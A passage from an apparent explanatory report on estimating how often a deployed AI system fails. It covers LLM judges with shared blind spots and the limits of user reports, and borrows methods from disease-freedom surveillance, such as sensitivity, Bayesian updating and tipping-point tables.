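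More judges do not help much if they are all wrong about the same outputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent ones, and that the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared mistakes across two different kinds of automated judge. Checking whether models contradict each other doesn't solve the problem either, because a shared error that is internally consistent produces no contradiction (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

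Shared blind spots can also make statistically corrected estimates too low. Suppose there are 8,000 failures and the judge cannot detect half of them. The developer measures the judge's TPR on old failures that a similar model had flagged and people had confirmed. This sample includes no failures from the blind spot, and the measured TPR is 80%. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives about 3,900 failures. To find the rest, people have to check randomly chosen outputs that the judge did not flag, preferably without seeing its verdict and with a reliable reference to compare against.

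### Freedom from disease

Animal-health authorities often have to decide whether a country is free of an infection that nobody has reported. Meletis and colleagues describe the task as deriving "evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The authority first chooses a design prevalence, the lowest share of animals or herds that would be infected if the disease were present. It then calculates the surveillance sensitivity, which is the chance that the system would have detected the disease at that prevalence. The design prevalence plays the same role as the safety limit, p0, and for n uses of an AI system the sensitivity is

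S = 1 − (1 − a × p0)ⁿ

Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk (2008), in *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation*, estimated the chance of detecting brucellosis in a flock by multiplying the probabilities of each step in detection. Brucellosis makes sheep and goats miscarry. For Switzerland, they assumed that a farmer who saw several miscarriages would call a vet 20% of the time, that the vet would take samples 50% of the time, and that the test would detect 95% of infections. The chance of detecting an infected flock with several miscarriages was therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 9.5%. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the disease was common and people were more alert, the chance was about 31%.

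They also assumed that nobody would report a miscarriage if it was the only one in the flock. An infected flock of fewer than 20 animals would have at most one, so its chance of detection was zero, and 81% of Swiss flocks were that small. Their figures imply that if 0.2% of flocks nationwide had the disease, a year of reporting would have only about a 29% chance of revealing it. Switzerland also tests a random sample of flocks every year.

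Using several kinds of surveillance together can raise the chance of detecting a problem. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applied this idea to a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway. If user reports have an 80% chance of revealing a fault and an independent audit has a 60% chance, together they have a 92% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.4).

The authority can then update its confidence after each period without a detection. If P is the earlier probability that the country is free and there are no false alarms, the new probability is

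P / (P + (1 − P) × (1 − S))

If S is 80% and the probability that the disease is absent starts at 50%, a month without a detection raises that probability to 83%, and a second month raises it to 96%. But the disease may return, and *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* put the monthly risk at about 1 in 1,000 for wild polio in Nigeria. The equivalent for an AI product is an update that introduces a new fault, which could be much more likely.

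This risk limits how confident anyone can become. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* shows that the probability of freedom levels off once each period's new risk cancels out its new evidence. If the developer updates the system every month and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the highest probability it can reach is about 99% when S is 80%. When S is 20%, it is about 79%, however many years pass without a report. (This assumes that updates never remove a fault by luck.)

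### How low would a have to be?

Often a developer can't measure a well but can still calculate the value at which its safety claim would fail. If the system failed exactly at the safety limit, there would be n × p0 failures. The tipping point is therefore

a = number of reports / (n × p0)

The claim fails if the true a is lower than this. For the system with 60 reports in a million outputs, the answer depends heavily on the limit:

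| Safety limit | Failures at the limit | Tipping point for a | Verdict if a is between 0.9% and 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.6% | Claim holds |
| 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 1.2% | Undecided |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 6% | Claim fails |

Allowing for chance in the number of reports raises each tipping point by about a quarter, which changes none of the verdicts.

The last column uses the range from the audit. Without an audit, the developer has to argue that values below the tipping point are implausible. Suppose that volunteers report 10% of planted errors. The claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 would then fail only if users were about 17 times less likely to report a real error than the volunteers were to report a planted one. Venkat and Anjali's study found about a twofold gap in detection, so this claim would hold even if the gap were several times larger. The claim of fewer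 than 1 in 1,000 would fail with a 1.7-fold gap, which is smaller than the gap in that study, so it is too weak to rely on.

When several assumptions are uncertain, a table can show which of them would overturn the conclusion. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* includes such a table for an island where 22 years of surveillance had found no infection. If an outbreak would infect at least 2% of koalas and the yearly risk of introduction is 7%, the probability that the island is free of infection is 96%. It drops to 85% if an outbreak might infect only 1%, and to 88% if the figure stays at 2% but the yearly risk is 20%. Readers who disagree with the researchers' assumptions can look up the result for different values.

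A developer should work out a separate tipping point for each serious kind of failure and each group of users. In the earlier case of a million uses without a report, the claim that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 required a, the share of failures that get reported, to be at least 3%. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous drug doses, nurses who compare each dose with a reference book would probably report more than 3% of them. Patients at home, who have nothing to compare the dose with and may blame the illness if they feel worse, could easily report less than 3%.
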